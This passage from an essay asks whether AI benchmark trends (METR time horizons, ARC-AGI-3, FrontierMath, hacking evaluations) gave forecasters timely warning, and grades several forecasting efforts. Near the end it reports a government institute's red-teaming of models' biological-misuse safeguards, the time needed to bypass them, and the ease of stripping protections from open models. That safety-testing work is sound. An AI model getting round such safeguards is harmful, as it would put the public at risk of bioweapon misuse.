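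Both slopes come from real data. METR (2026), in a note on the method's limits, puts the long-run doubling time at six to seven months. ryan_greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, estimated a doubling time of about 210 days (seven months) historically, 185 days (six months) in 2024 and 135 days (four and a half months) in 2025.

The five-hour starting point is uncertain too. It is roughly METR's December 2025 estimate for Claude Opus 4.5, which had a 95 percent confidence interval of 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. The table shows how many months it would take to reach a 160-hour horizon from each starting point.

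| Starting horizon | Doubling every 7 months | Doubling every 4 months |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hour 49 minutes | 45 | 26 |
| 5 hours | 35 | 20 |
| 20 hours 25 minutes | 21 | 12 |

The official could have between one and almost four years. Fitting a line through many models narrows this range, because errors for individual models partly cancel. Errors that affect all models alike don't cancel, but they don't change the slope. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalyzes the data to allow for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every version, but a plausible systematic error would make the horizons themselves 2.3 times too long or too short. At these slopes, that would shift the trend by five to eight months. ErnestScribbler could not test whether METR had given the harder tasks to more skilled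 people, which could also bias the slope.

The reliability the official requires matters just as much. With b at 0.6, a model that succeeds at 80 percent of 160-hour tasks has a 50 percent horizon of about 800 hours. Getting there from a 50 percent horizon of 160 hours takes another 2.3 doublings, or 9 to 16 months.

The doubling time may not stay constant either. If it starts at seven months and each doubling takes 10 percent less time than the last, five doublings take 29 months instead of 35, and the horizon becomes infinite after 70 months. An infinite horizon makes sense for an AI that could do any task a person can, because it would have no longest task. But METR warns in its note that there is little data on how fast doublings will shorten. In the AI Futures Project's forecasting model, changing only this rate can move the arrival of a fully automated programmer from 2028 to 2050.

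### From under 1 percent to 100 in eight months

A curve can be extended only from a stretch where scores are rising, and some tests have almost no such stretch. The ARC Prize Foundation launched ARC-AGI-3 in March 2026. The test puts an agent into interactive puzzle environments without stating any rules or goal (Faisal, 2026, *ARC Prize 2026*). The foundation's paper *ARC-AGI-3* reported at the launch that people could solve every environment and that frontier models scored under 1 percent.

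The later scores depend on the harness, the program that connects a model to the test. The foundation's standard harness lets a model carry forward notes it selects. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 percent with this harness in September, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. The same model scored 99.9 percent with OpenAI's harness, according to Constantin's *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model* (2026). In November its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, became the first model to reach 100 percent, according to TecStudio's *GPT-6.2 Astra faz 100% no ARC-AGI-3, mas usuários apontam falhas* (2026). That run also used a set-up adapted to OpenAI's models. With the standard harness, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3 percent, according to ARC Prize figures quoted in Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026).

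| ARC-AGI-3 score (%) | Standard set-up | Set-up for OpenAI's models |
|---|---|---|
| March 2026, frontier models | under 1 | none reported |
| September 2026, GPT-6 Astra | 62.7 | 99.9 |
| November 2026, GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3 | 100 |

In March, forecasters had no trend to extrapolate. By September, the test was either more than half solved or saturated, depending on the harness. Anyone who wanted to use the model for harm could also write a better harness, so the standard score is more likely to understate what people can do with it.

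Scores on a benchmark can rise quickly when its tasks are about equally hard, because a model that can do one can soon do most of them. Epoch AI's formula represents this with a high value of s. Going from 1 percent to 63 percent takes a capability gain of 5.1/s. Frontier models gained 0.55 units a year in the data that Ho and colleagues used, so the rise would take 22 months if s is 5 and less than six months if s is 20.

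Combining tests only partly solves this problem. Ho and colleagues think their method overestimates the difficulty of the newest benchmarks, because almost all the available scores are close to zero, where the curve is flat. Forecasts of when models will master such a benchmark will therefore tend to give dates that are too late.

### When the test runs out of hard tasks

METR's measure has also become less precise for the models that matter most, because it contains few long tasks. *How to game the METR plot* (2025) criticizes people for drawing large conclusions from 14 samples. Claude 3.7 Sonnet succeeded at about 60 percent of tasks that took people one to two hours, yet its estimated horizon was 59 minutes because it failed every task of two to four hours, which pulled the whole fitted curve down.

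By February 2026 the best models could do most of the tasks. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives Claude Opus 4.6 a horizon of about 12 hours, with a confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The top of that interval is more than three and a half doublings above the bottom, or 15 to 25 months of progress. In May METR added a notice that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. The original series ended that month. METR's update with much longer tasks, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), didn't come out until 20 November, and its full title adds that these capabilities are getting harder to measure.

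The trend may not continue in a straight line for longer tasks. Nguyen and Fithian estimated how hard each task was for AI systems and compared that with the human times. Difficulty rose steadily with length except between about 2 and 30 minutes, where it hardly rose. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. They don't dispute that measured horizons grew exponentially, but they see no reason why tasks longer than those in the suite should follow the same pattern. Extrapolating from five hours to 160 assumes that they do. Lewis's *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* (2026) extends the objection to every measure of AI capability. A degree on a thermometer is roughly the same amount of heat everywhere on the scale, but nobody has a comparable unit for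 ability, so a steeper line may not mean faster improvement.

Scores can also rise because test questions get into the training data. If a model can solve 40 percent of a test but has also memorised the answers to a fifth of the questions, it will score 52 percent. If scores normally rise 12 points a year, this looks like an extra year of progress. To limit this problem, METR keeps some tasks private and tests open models only through providers that agree to retain no data.

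Keeping developers from training on similar tasks is harder. Any task that a computer can grade is also suitable for reinforcement learning, and developers train on many of them. METR's note concludes that to avoid overestimating real-world performance, benchmark makers have to build tasks more realistic than the developers' own, which is difficult.

### Evidence that progress has sped up

All these problems matter more because the slope has changed. *METR Time Horizons* calculates that horizons have been growing about tenfold a year, compared with about threefold before 2024, and notes that Epoch AI's index also began to rise roughly twice as fast in early 2024. The essay acknowledges that METR's choice of programming tasks, which developers have focused on, may exaggerate the change.

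Epoch AI has a similar reservation about its finding that three of four measures accelerated. All three lean heavily on programming and mathematics, where computers can check the answers. The fourth had only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so the test might have missed an acceleration.

More recent scores point to a further increase in the pace of improvement. According to *The Epoch Brief* of 11 November 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174 on the index, above the earlier trend. GPT-6 Astra had set the previous record of 169 about two months earlier. At 14 points a year, a five-point gain would take more than four months.

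A few high scores could reflect a single jump rather than a steeper trend. Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* raises this possibility about Anthropic's Claude Mythos, which might have benefited from an unusually large increase in training compute that the company could not repeat. A single jump brings every forecast date forward by the same few months, while a steeper slope brings distant dates forward by more than near ones, so the difference matters most for long-term planning.

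METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026, where they had access to internal data and held about fifteen interviews. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports their finding that scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as over the previous nineteen months, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR judged overall that the pace of progress on well-specified tasks had doubled, though it would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times.

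The estimate fell to 1.4 when METR included other developers' models. METR did not determine whether this was because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would make its later progress look faster than it was, or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' models.

METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration, as Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*. It tentatively guessed that AI itself accounted for about 80 percent of the current speed-up, by helping researchers build the next models. An experiment gives this guess some support. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) randomly assigned people either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5 to help them make a training program run faster. Those with Fable 5 needed 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight.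 But this was a pilot with one task, and AI progress also depends on computing power and choosing the right experiments.

Outsiders could not have worked out most of this. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that someone who looked only at public models could reasonably see one jump, at Mythos, and otherwise an unchanged pace. That reading is untenable once the internal models are included. Those models are also hard for outsiders to check, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Even with that evidence, people could disagree about whether Anthropic's early-warning threshold had already been crossed. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found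 it plausible that the company's mid-July models had crossed it.

A single new estimate led the AI Futures Project to revise its detailed forecast. The group took METR's figures to mean that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) admit that even the most aggressive version of their model, less than three months old, had given under a 4 percent chance of an effect that large by November. They now expect AI that can replace a company's human researchers in 2027, whereas the most bullish of them had previously put the even-odds date at the end of 2028. They had not foreseen the change in slope from the public data they used.

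### Much shorter horizons in real work

Ramez Naam makes the opposite complaint, that the curves exaggerate what AI can do. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares them with OpenAI and Google data on how well each company's models do its staff's work. Naam used scores on Epoch AI's index to estimate the time horizons METR would have found for the same models. At 80 percent success, these estimates were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times as long as Google's. For the best models as of 1 September, the same method gives a horizon of 26.7 hours, 133 times OpenAI's central estimate of about 12 minutes.

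Naam also says that the gap is growing, because OpenAI's internal horizon rose much more slowly between June and October than the extrapolations predict.

Critics have replied that the index may be the wrong basis for the comparison, that Anthropic may be far ahead of the two companies, and that some real tasks may be impossible. The last objection matters more than it seems to. If 15 percent of the tasks that staff give to AI cannot be done as stated, a model must succeed at 94 percent of the others to reach 80 percent overall. With b at 0.6, this makes the 80 percent horizon five times shorter, which would still leave most of a 33-fold gap unexplained. If more than 20 percent of the tasks were impossible, no model would have an 80 percent horizon.

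METR has not claimed that its time horizons carry over to other work. Its tasks are self-contained and have clear criteria for success, and it compares its human completion times to those of a new hire who doesn't know the project. On tasks that involve looking at a computer screen, it found horizons 40 to 100 times shorter than on software tasks. The November update included work that calls for judgment, such as designing new tests of AI. METR's staff considered none of the AI-designed tests useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

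Epoch AI got a similar result with tasks from its own work. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026) reports that none of six recent models met the standard Epoch expects of its employees on any task. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65 percent against that standard and Fable 5.2 averaged 82 percent, although the two roughly tie on the index. The models tended to reuse existing ideas and settle for their first attempt.

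But the count of zero successes is an all-or-nothing score, like Ben's count of completed attacks, and the averages, like Ann's, don't show how close a model is to passing. Two Claude models did match a paid contractor at analysing a data centre, so models could already do at least one kind of real work.

If Naam's gap is constant, forecasters can allow for it and the benchmark curve is still useful for warning. A factor of 33 is about five doublings, so models would manage month-long tasks in ordinary office work 20 to 35 months after the benchmark horizon reached a month. If the gap keeps widening, forecasters cannot convert benchmark dates into dates for real work. The period from June to October is too short to show which is happening. Staff may hand over harder jobs as models improve, which would hold down the measured success rate even if ability were rising quickly.

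## How forecasts made from these trends turned out

If public scaling trends give warning, people who extended them should have made better forecasts than people who did not. Several groups have published dated forecasts of benchmark scores since 2021, so anyone can check this. Most forecasters underestimated progress. Those who relied on trends were usually more accurate, except in mathematics, where hardly anyone's forecast was close.

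### The contests of 2021 and 2022

In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a professor at Berkeley, offered prizes for predicting the best scores that AI would reach on four benchmarks by 30 June of each of the next four years. The entrants were professional forecasters on Hypermind, a platform that pays people according to how accurate their probabilities are. Two of the benchmarks were MATH, a set of competition problems that a model has to answer without being given options, and MMLU, the multiple-choice exam.

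In *AI forecasting one year in*, Steinhardt (2022) compared the first forecasts with the results. Forecasters predicted that the best model in June 2022 would score 12.7 percent on MATH, but it scored 50.3 percent. On MMLU they predicted 57.1 percent, and the best score was about 68 percent. Both results were far outside the range they had thought likely. They came closer on the other two benchmarks, somewhat underestimating progress on a video test and overestimating it on a test that used images altered to fool a model.

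A single model caused the miss on MATH. The best score was 6.9 percent when the contest opened, and it hardly moved until Google's Minerva raised it to 50.3 percent on the last day that counted. If Google had published one day later, the same forecast would have looked slightly too optimistic. But the forecasters had not expected a score above 50 percent until 2025, and Steinhardt had thought even that surprisingly bold. He also paid Samotsvety, a forecasting group with a good record, for a separate prediction, and the group gave only about a one-in-four chance of a score above 50.3 percent by 2026.

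The forecasters had few past scores to extrapolate from, because developers had tested few models on MATH. A reader of Steinhardt's article suggested looking at how fast scores had risen on other new benchmarks. On LAMBADA, for example, the best score rose from 7.3 to 49 percent within a year of the test's publication. Nobody could have predicted Minerva's score from that, but it gave the forecasters a reason to allow for a much wider range of scores.

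Steinhardt then made his own forecasts for June 2023, which he graded in *AI forecasting two years in* (2023). He looked at the overall trend and listed specific ways models might improve, such as larger size and better prompting. The MATH result, 69.6 percent, and the MMLU result were both near the middle of his ranges. The crowd on Metaculus, a public forecasting site, did slightly better than he did. The Hypermind forecasters again predicted far too low a score on MMLU, with a median of 72.5 percent. Steinhardt had pointed out beforehand that combining two already published methods would give about 74 percent.

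The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute held between June and October 2022, compared superforecasters with experts in particular fields, with 169 participants in all. Superforecasters are people with an outstanding record in earlier contests, mostly on geopolitics. By mid-2025, 38 of the questions had answers, and the institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that the two groups had been about equally accurate overall. However, the institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* found that respondents underestimated AI progress, and that superforecasters underestimated it most.

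The superforecasters initially gave only a 5 percent chance that any model would score above 55 percent on MATH by 2024, but one did by June 2023. Most of them had probably not seen the Minerva result, and Steinhardt thought some may have run out of time. Still, they knew about the earlier scores and misjudged how fast such scores can change. A plausible reason is that in geopolitics it is usually right to assume that next year will be much like this one.

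AI researchers were not reliably better forecasters. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) describes a mid-2022 survey in which they expected it to be years before AI could write a high school history essay. OpenAI released ChatGPT a few months later. Steinhardt suspected that experts do better when they write down numbers and have some incentive to be right. Sarma and colleagues recommend regular contests in forecasting six to 24 months ahead, so that governments can learn which kinds of forecaster to trust on longer-range questions.

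### What the expert panel expected

The largest effort of this kind is the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which the Forecasting Research Institute started in June 2025. Its 339 experts include highly cited AI scientists, economists, policy specialists and technical staff at AI companies (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*). Every month or so they answer five or six questions, as do groups of superforecasters and members of the public.

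An early question was about FrontierMath, a benchmark of original problems that can take a specialist hours or days. The best score at the time was 19 percent. The median expert expected 75 percent by 2030, and the median member of the public expected 50 percent. Only 23 percent of the experts expected 90 percent or more by then. A model reached 94 percent in September 2026.

That figure comes from *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026). Benjamin Todd, who writes about AI timelines, joined the panel in August 2025 and later graded its forecasts and his own. The table combines his figures with the institute's.

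| Measure | Panel's forecast | Todd's forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 75% by 2030 (experts) | 32% by end of 2026, 97% in 2030 | 40% at end of 2025, 94% in September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro | 14% in 2026, 33% by end of 2030 (experts) | 23% by end of 2026 | 53% by end of 2025 |
| Time horizon at 80% success | 3.4 hours by end of 2026 (experts), 3.5 (superforecasters) | 6 hours | 3 hours 6 minutes in May 2026 |
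| Annualised revenue | $90 billion for OpenAI and Anthropic by end of 2026 (superforecasters) | $225 billion for frontier companies | $100 billion for OpenAI and Anthropic by July 2026 |

Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026) notes that an update in June 2026 addressed errors in 42 percent of the FrontierMath problems. The 40 percent and 94 percent scores therefore come from different versions of the test, and some of the rise may come from the corrections.

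The panel's question used a small part of LiveCodeBench Pro, a set of hard programming problems. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached the experts' forecast for 2030 just after the survey closed in December 2025, scoring 33 percent. A reader pointed out that this meant solving five of 15 problems. Four earlier models had each solved one, and together they had solved three different problems. Todd's 53 percent would be eight problems. Even with so few problems, going from one solved to eight in a few weeks is hard to reconcile with a forecast of 14 percent for the following year.

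The panel's reasoning is clearer in the time-horizon forecasts, which apparently extended the older, slower trend of doubling every seven months. When the institute asked in April 2026, the best measured horizon at 80 percent success was 1.5 hours. Doubling every seven months would bring it to about 3.4 hours by the end of the year, which is what the median expert predicted. Doubling every four months would bring it to about 6.4 hours, close to Todd's forecast. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* acknowledges that METR measured 3 hours 6 minutes on 8 May, before the survey closed.

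The panel's longer-term forecasts were slower than even the slow trend. The median expert expected a horizon of eight hours in 2030, but doubling every seven months would reach that by September 2027. Going from 3.4 hours at the end of 2026 to eight hours in 2030 implies a doubling time of at least 29 months. The superforecasters expected eight hours in 2028, so they were closer to the trend than the experts on this question.

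### How the choice of forecasts changes the result

Todd concludes that superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most, AI experts did somewhat better, and only the leaders of AI companies were too optimistic, though not by much. His rule of thumb is that what the leaders predicted would happen in six months took six to eighteen months.

AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) makes the leaders look much worse. The website grades the "loudest" public predictions about AI and had settled five by September 2026. Only the prediction that AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) by 2025 had come true. The other four were all too optimistic about AI, including Amodei's prediction that it would write 90 percent of code by 2025 and Elon Musk's that it would be smarter than any human by the end of that year. People remember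 bold predictions, so a collection of famous ones will make AI seem overhyped, whereas the median of a large panel is rarely bold. Hit-or-miss scoring also treats a prediction that comes true a few months late the same as one that never does.

Todd's scoring is itself biased toward finding that forecasts were too low, because he published it on 24 October 2026 and many of the forecasts were for the end of the year. By that date, results could already have passed a forecast and shown it was too low, but a forecast they had not yet reached could still come true. His own revenue forecast of $225 billion may be one of these. The bias is far too small to explain the misses on FrontierMath and LiveCodeBench Pro, but it makes the errors in the closer forecasts look more one-sided than they were.

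### Forecasters who followed the curves

The clearest evidence for reading trends comes from a survey that the website AI Digest ran around the start of 2025. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares the median forecasts of the survey's 421 respondents with the best scores at the end of that year.

| Benchmark | Start of survey | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
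| RE-Bench (machine-learning research tasks; 1 = human expert) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (software problems) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (computer security contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |

Respondents to the AI Digest survey expected the FrontierMath score to reach 40 percent in 2025. Months later, with the score at 19 percent, Todd forecast only 32 percent for the end of 2026, and he was more bullish than most of the LEAP panel. But the survey drew its respondents mainly from the site's followers, and half of them expected AI to outperform people at every task by 2030. Because the group was selected for expecting fast progress, its forecasts will look skilled in any year when progress is fast.

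Respondents who expected such AI by 2030 forecast no more accurately than those who expected it later, which counts against that explanation. Extending the recent scores seems to have helped more than holding a particular view about where AI was heading. A new data point also helped. During the survey, OpenAI announced o3, which raised the FrontierMath score from 2 to 24 percent, and the organisers updated the reference figures.

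The forecasts were furthest off on Cybench, the only one of the five benchmarks about hacking. Many of the respondents who explained their forecasts had not extended the trend and just said the test was hard. Others thought companies would avoid reporting high scores because they would attract attention. OpenAI also raised its rating of biological and chemical risk sooner than the respondents expected.

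The AI Futures Project, by contrast, predicted faster progress than occurred. Its scenario *AI 2027*, published in April 2025, described month by month how AI might come to automate AI research. In *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) compared the actual pace of events with the scenario's. For example, OpenAI was worth $300 billion in April 2025, and the scenario had the leading company worth $500 billion by June. OpenAI reached that value in October, so progress on this measure ran at about a third of the predicted pace. Across all their quantitative measures, progress ran at roughly 65 percent of the predicted pace. By July 2026, with more data, they estimated about 75 percent.

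At 65 percent of the predicted pace, two years of predicted progress take about three years. The median LEAP expert was further off on FrontierMath, where the forecast for 2030 came true more than three years early. The scenario underestimated revenue, with the largest AI company earning $38 billion a year by September 2026. Todd puts Anthropic's figure at around $65 billion.

The grading also revealed an error in a graph the group had published. Measured time horizons almost exactly matched the group's forecasting model, but they were rising at only 66 percent of the pace shown in the graph. Anyone who relied on the graph for warning saw a steeper curve than the forecasters intended. The forecasters have since moved their dates both later and earlier. In February 2026, Kokotajlo expected the full automation of coding in 2029 and Lifland expected it in the early 2030s. In November, the project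 brought its dates forward because of METR's figures on Anthropic.

Forecasters have also predicted when AI would match them at forecasting. The Forecasting Research Institute's *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters* extended a trend in scores on ForecastBench, the institute's test of forecasting ability, and estimated that AI would match superforecasters in November 2026, with a 95 percent interval from January 2026 to November 2027. The superforecasters' median forecast was 2028, according to Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench*. By July 2026 the institute judged that AI had probably matched them, according to its *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*.

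Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, disputes that finding in *Not So Fast*, arguing that the institute compared new models with old human forecasts and that superforecasters normally discuss questions in teams and update their answers. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, supports the institute with a separate contest, reporting a statistical tie between ten Metaculus professionals and the ten best AI systems, although four of the professionals beat every individual system. If parity did arrive by July, the straight-line extrapolation predicted it four months too late, and the experts on forecasting predicted it at least a year and a half too late.

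### Three mistakes and what they cost

Some forecasters ignored the trend, even though the data was public and they had the current score. They judged by how hard the test seemed, as with Cybench, or assumed without giving a reason that progress would slow sharply, as the LEAP experts did in their forecasts for 2030. This shows that publishing a curve is not enough to get even well-informed people to use it, though it doesn't count against premise 4.

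Others read the trend and then made their forecasts more cautious. Todd says he did this in 2025, when nobody could tell whether the faster progress since 2024 would last. His forecasts often fell about halfway between the old trend and the new one. This is a reasonable way to treat an uncertain change, but it gives late warning if the faster trend continues. For example, a forecaster might assume that the time horizon doubles every 5.5 months, as a compromise between the older trend of seven months and the newer one of four. If it actually doubles every four months, five doublings will take 20 months instead of the forecast 27.5, and an official relying on the forecast would be 7.5 months late.

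Todd also misjudged what steady progress looks like on a percentage scale. He had not fully appreciated that going from 2 to 4 percent is as large a step as going from 10 to 20, so he would have expected the same progress to raise a score of 10 percent to about 12. Epoch AI's S-shaped formula supports his corrected view, since the gain in capability that raises a model's score from 2 to 4 percent would raise a score of 10 percent to about 18.5 on the same test.

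Cotra read the trend correctly, but progress then sped up. On 14 January 2026, when the best model's horizon at 50 percent success was about five hours, she noted that the trend since 2019 implied slightly under 20 hours by the end of the year. She raised her median to 24 hours in case progress had already sped up, and gave a one-in-five chance of more than 40. In February, METR estimated a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6. That estimate was very uncertain, but the model had also solved 14 of METR's 19 longest tasks at least some of the time. In March, Cotra concluded that it was no longer plausible for agents to reach only 24 hours by the end of the year, and guessed more than 100.

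Only this last kind of error comes from the trend itself, and reading the curve more carefully would not have prevented it. Forecasters can still give a wider range and revise it often. Cotra withdrew her forecast within two months, so someone following her forecasts would have had most of the year to adjust.

Her other forecasts for 2026 have done better. In August she scored ten of them in *Hurtling through 2026* (2026), on the blog Planned Obsolescence. She had given five tasks an 80 percent chance by the end of the year and five harder ones a 20 percent chance. By her account, AI had done, or probably done, three of the easier tasks, including beating a Pokémon game and solving the hardest IMO problem. It had arguably done one of the harder ones, a publishable paper in mathematics or theoretical computer science, but was nowhere near organising a wedding. A 20 percent chance implies about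 one success in five by the end of the year, and AI had arguably reached that by August, so these forecasts look about right, if slightly low. Cotra notes that she chose tasks that were easy to specify, and that such tasks tend to be easier for AI.

### The surprise in mathematics

Mathematics is the hardest case for the claim that the trends gave warning. Todd cites a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers who had published at leading conferences. Their median forecast for when AI would solve an unsolved problem like those of the Millennium Prize was about 2054. The Clay Mathematics Institute chose the seven Millennium Prize problems in 2000 as the most important in the field, and people had solved one by then.

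In August and September 2025, LEAP asked its members how likely AI was to solve one of the problems or help substantially in solving one. The median forecast by 2030 was about 20 percent among both experts and superforecasters. By 2040, the median expert forecast was 60 percent, but a quarter of the experts gave 81 percent or more and another quarter gave 30 percent or less.

Todd reports that in September 2026 AI solved the Millennium Prize Problem on the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid flow. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of another Millennium Prize Problem, the Riemann hypothesis. He had found the proof with Claude (Understanding AI, *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, 2026). The researchers' median date was 28 years too late, and the LEAP panel had thought such a result unlikely even by 2030.

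No public curve implied this proof. FrontierMath scores rose very quickly, but the problems have known answers that a computer can check, and a score of 94 percent leaves almost no room to measure ability beyond them. Todd had expected a larger gap between solving such problems and having new ideas, and gave AI a 7 percent chance of solving a Millennium problem by the end of 2027. Extrapolating from time horizons would have misled him further. One mathematician working full-time on the Riemann hypothesis since 1859 would have spent about 330,000 hours, which is 16 doublings from the five-hour horizon of December 2025. Even at four months per doubling, the horizon would not reach that length until 2031. This calculation applies a measure of software tasks far outside its range, but public graphs offered little else for estimating a date. OpenAI did not publish its loss figures until two days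 after the proof.

Anyone watching mathematics closely in the summer of 2026 could have seen that AI was changing the field. Epoch AI's *AI in math* reports that the share of mathematics preprints acknowledging AI use rose from 4 percent in April to 25 percent in August. By then AI agents had also settled more than a dozen open questions with computer-checked proofs. This was strategic warning in Davis's sense, but it came about a month before the Navier–Stokes result and three months before the one on the Riemann hypothesis.

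The most accurate forecasters had sources other than these trends. Early in 2025 Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said his company might be a year and a half from solving a Millennium problem. Later press reports suggested he meant Navier–Stokes. He was right about the timing and apparently about the problem, although another company solved it. Todd also credits Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, with a July 2025 prediction of the progress in mathematics. The AI critic Gary Marcus called that forecast "pure fantasy".

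Dan Mayland, a superforecaster who works on LEAP, gave more weight to Hassabis's remark than to anything else. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, he explains that the historical record pointed the other way, since the problems had been around for about a century on average and people had solved only one. He had to decide whether Hassabis was exaggerating, and he settled on 40 percent by 2030, about twice the panel's median. His advantage came from judging a source, as an intelligence analyst would, rather than extending a trend.

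Mayland gave only 2 percent for 2027 because the Clay institute waits at least two years after publication before it recognises a solution, so a proof from late 2026 can't count until late 2028. His forecast may therefore score well, though it would have been a poor guide to what AI could do by 2027. People who use forecasts as warnings need to know exactly what the question required.

### Good on technology, poor on politics

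In *Forecasting alpha is running out* (2026), Nardo argues that people who forecast from AI trends have earned their reputation on technical questions but do much worse on others. The main example is *What 2026 Looks Like*, which Daniel Kokotajlo, later a co-author of *AI 2027*, wrote in 2021. He foresaw that text predictors would become chatbots, then write notes to themselves while reasoning, then act as agents. He also expected the largest training run of 2024 to use about 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which Nardo counts as correct. But Kokotajlo expected the internet to split into separate ideological networks and AI to change people's political views, and he now says he was probably wrong about persuasion. *AI 2027* predicted that China would merge its AI laboratories by mid-2026, but DeepSeek and its rivals still compete.

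Nardo relies mostly on one forecaster, and "political" covers very different kinds of predictions. The AI Digest survey found a similar pattern, though. Its respondents did well on benchmarks but expected 2 percent of Americans to name technology as the country's most important problem by the end of 2025, and only about 0.6 percent did. They also expected the leading companies to earn $16 billion a year, about half the true figure, so economic effects can exceed a forecast as well as fall short of it.

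Nardo thinks this weakness will matter more from now on, because the future of AI increasingly depends on questions such as whether the United States and China will negotiate. Nobody can answer those from a graph of benchmark scores. Such a graph may not be enough to predict harm either. Kokotajlo expected a great surge of AI propaganda, and models did become able to write it. He says that some appeared, but much less than he had feared.

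## From benchmark scores to danger: hacking, codebreaking and biology

Premise 5 is that danger rises with benchmark scores. Hacking is a better test of this than propaganda, because several groups had measured models' hacking ability for years before a developer built a model it considered too dangerous to release widely.

### What lies between a score and a break-in

Suppose a model completes a simulated attack in 3 of 10 attempts, and each attempt costs $1,000. A successful break-in then costs about $3,300 on average. With a weaker model that succeeds only 1 percent of the time, a break-in costs $100,000, which a criminal might pay to get into a bank but not a dental practice. If the price of an attempt drops to $10, the weaker model can break into the dental practice for $1,000, although its score hasn't changed.

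The cost of sophisticated attacks has protected most people until now. *Offense at Scale*, by Irregular, a company that tests AI models' hacking skills, explains that most defences have assumed "attacker scarcity". Sophisticated attacks required rare experts and a lot of their time, so few organisations had to worry about them. A model no better than those experts could still do great harm if it made such attacks cheap.

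Danger also depends on who can use the model. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, tried to get around two models' protections against biological misuse. According to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, this took an expert 10 minutes with the first model and more than seven hours with the second, released six months later. Two models with the same biology score could differ this much in how easily a criminal could use them. Anyone can easily remove the protections from an open model.

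Most hacking benchmarks also leave out the victim's defences and the advantages that defenders and attackers each have. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) lists advantages on both sides. Defenders can watch their own networks, and attackers have to get through every layer of protection. But attackers need to succeed only once, and they choose whom to strike and when.

### The hacking curves before April 2026

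In *AI task length horizons in offensive cybersecurity*, Peters (2025) applied METR's time-horizon method to five sets of hacking tasks, which took experts from half a second to 25 hours. AISI applied the method to its own tasks and published the result in December 2025. Lyptus Research released a third estimate around the start of April 2026, based on tests with ten security professionals, as reported in The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*.

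| Source | Best models tested | Task length at 50% success | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peters | mid-2025 | 6 minutes | 5 months |
| UK AI Security Institute | mid-2025 | over an hour | 8 months at most |
| Lyptus Research | early 2026 | about 3 hours | 5.7 months since 2024 |

All three found rapid growth, but Peters' and AISI's estimates of the level models had reached by the same summer differed by at least a factor of ten. At Peters' doubling time, a factor of ten is about 17 months of progress. Peters called the work a rough research note, and AISI relied on experts' guesses of how long its tasks would take, so neither figure was a firm starting point for a forecast.

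AISI also reported in December that models completed half of the tasks suited to someone with less than a year's experience, up from under 9 percent in late 2023. One model had completed a task that normally requires over ten years' experience, but models still struggled with realistic multi-stage attacks. AISI added that the report "should not be read as a forecast".

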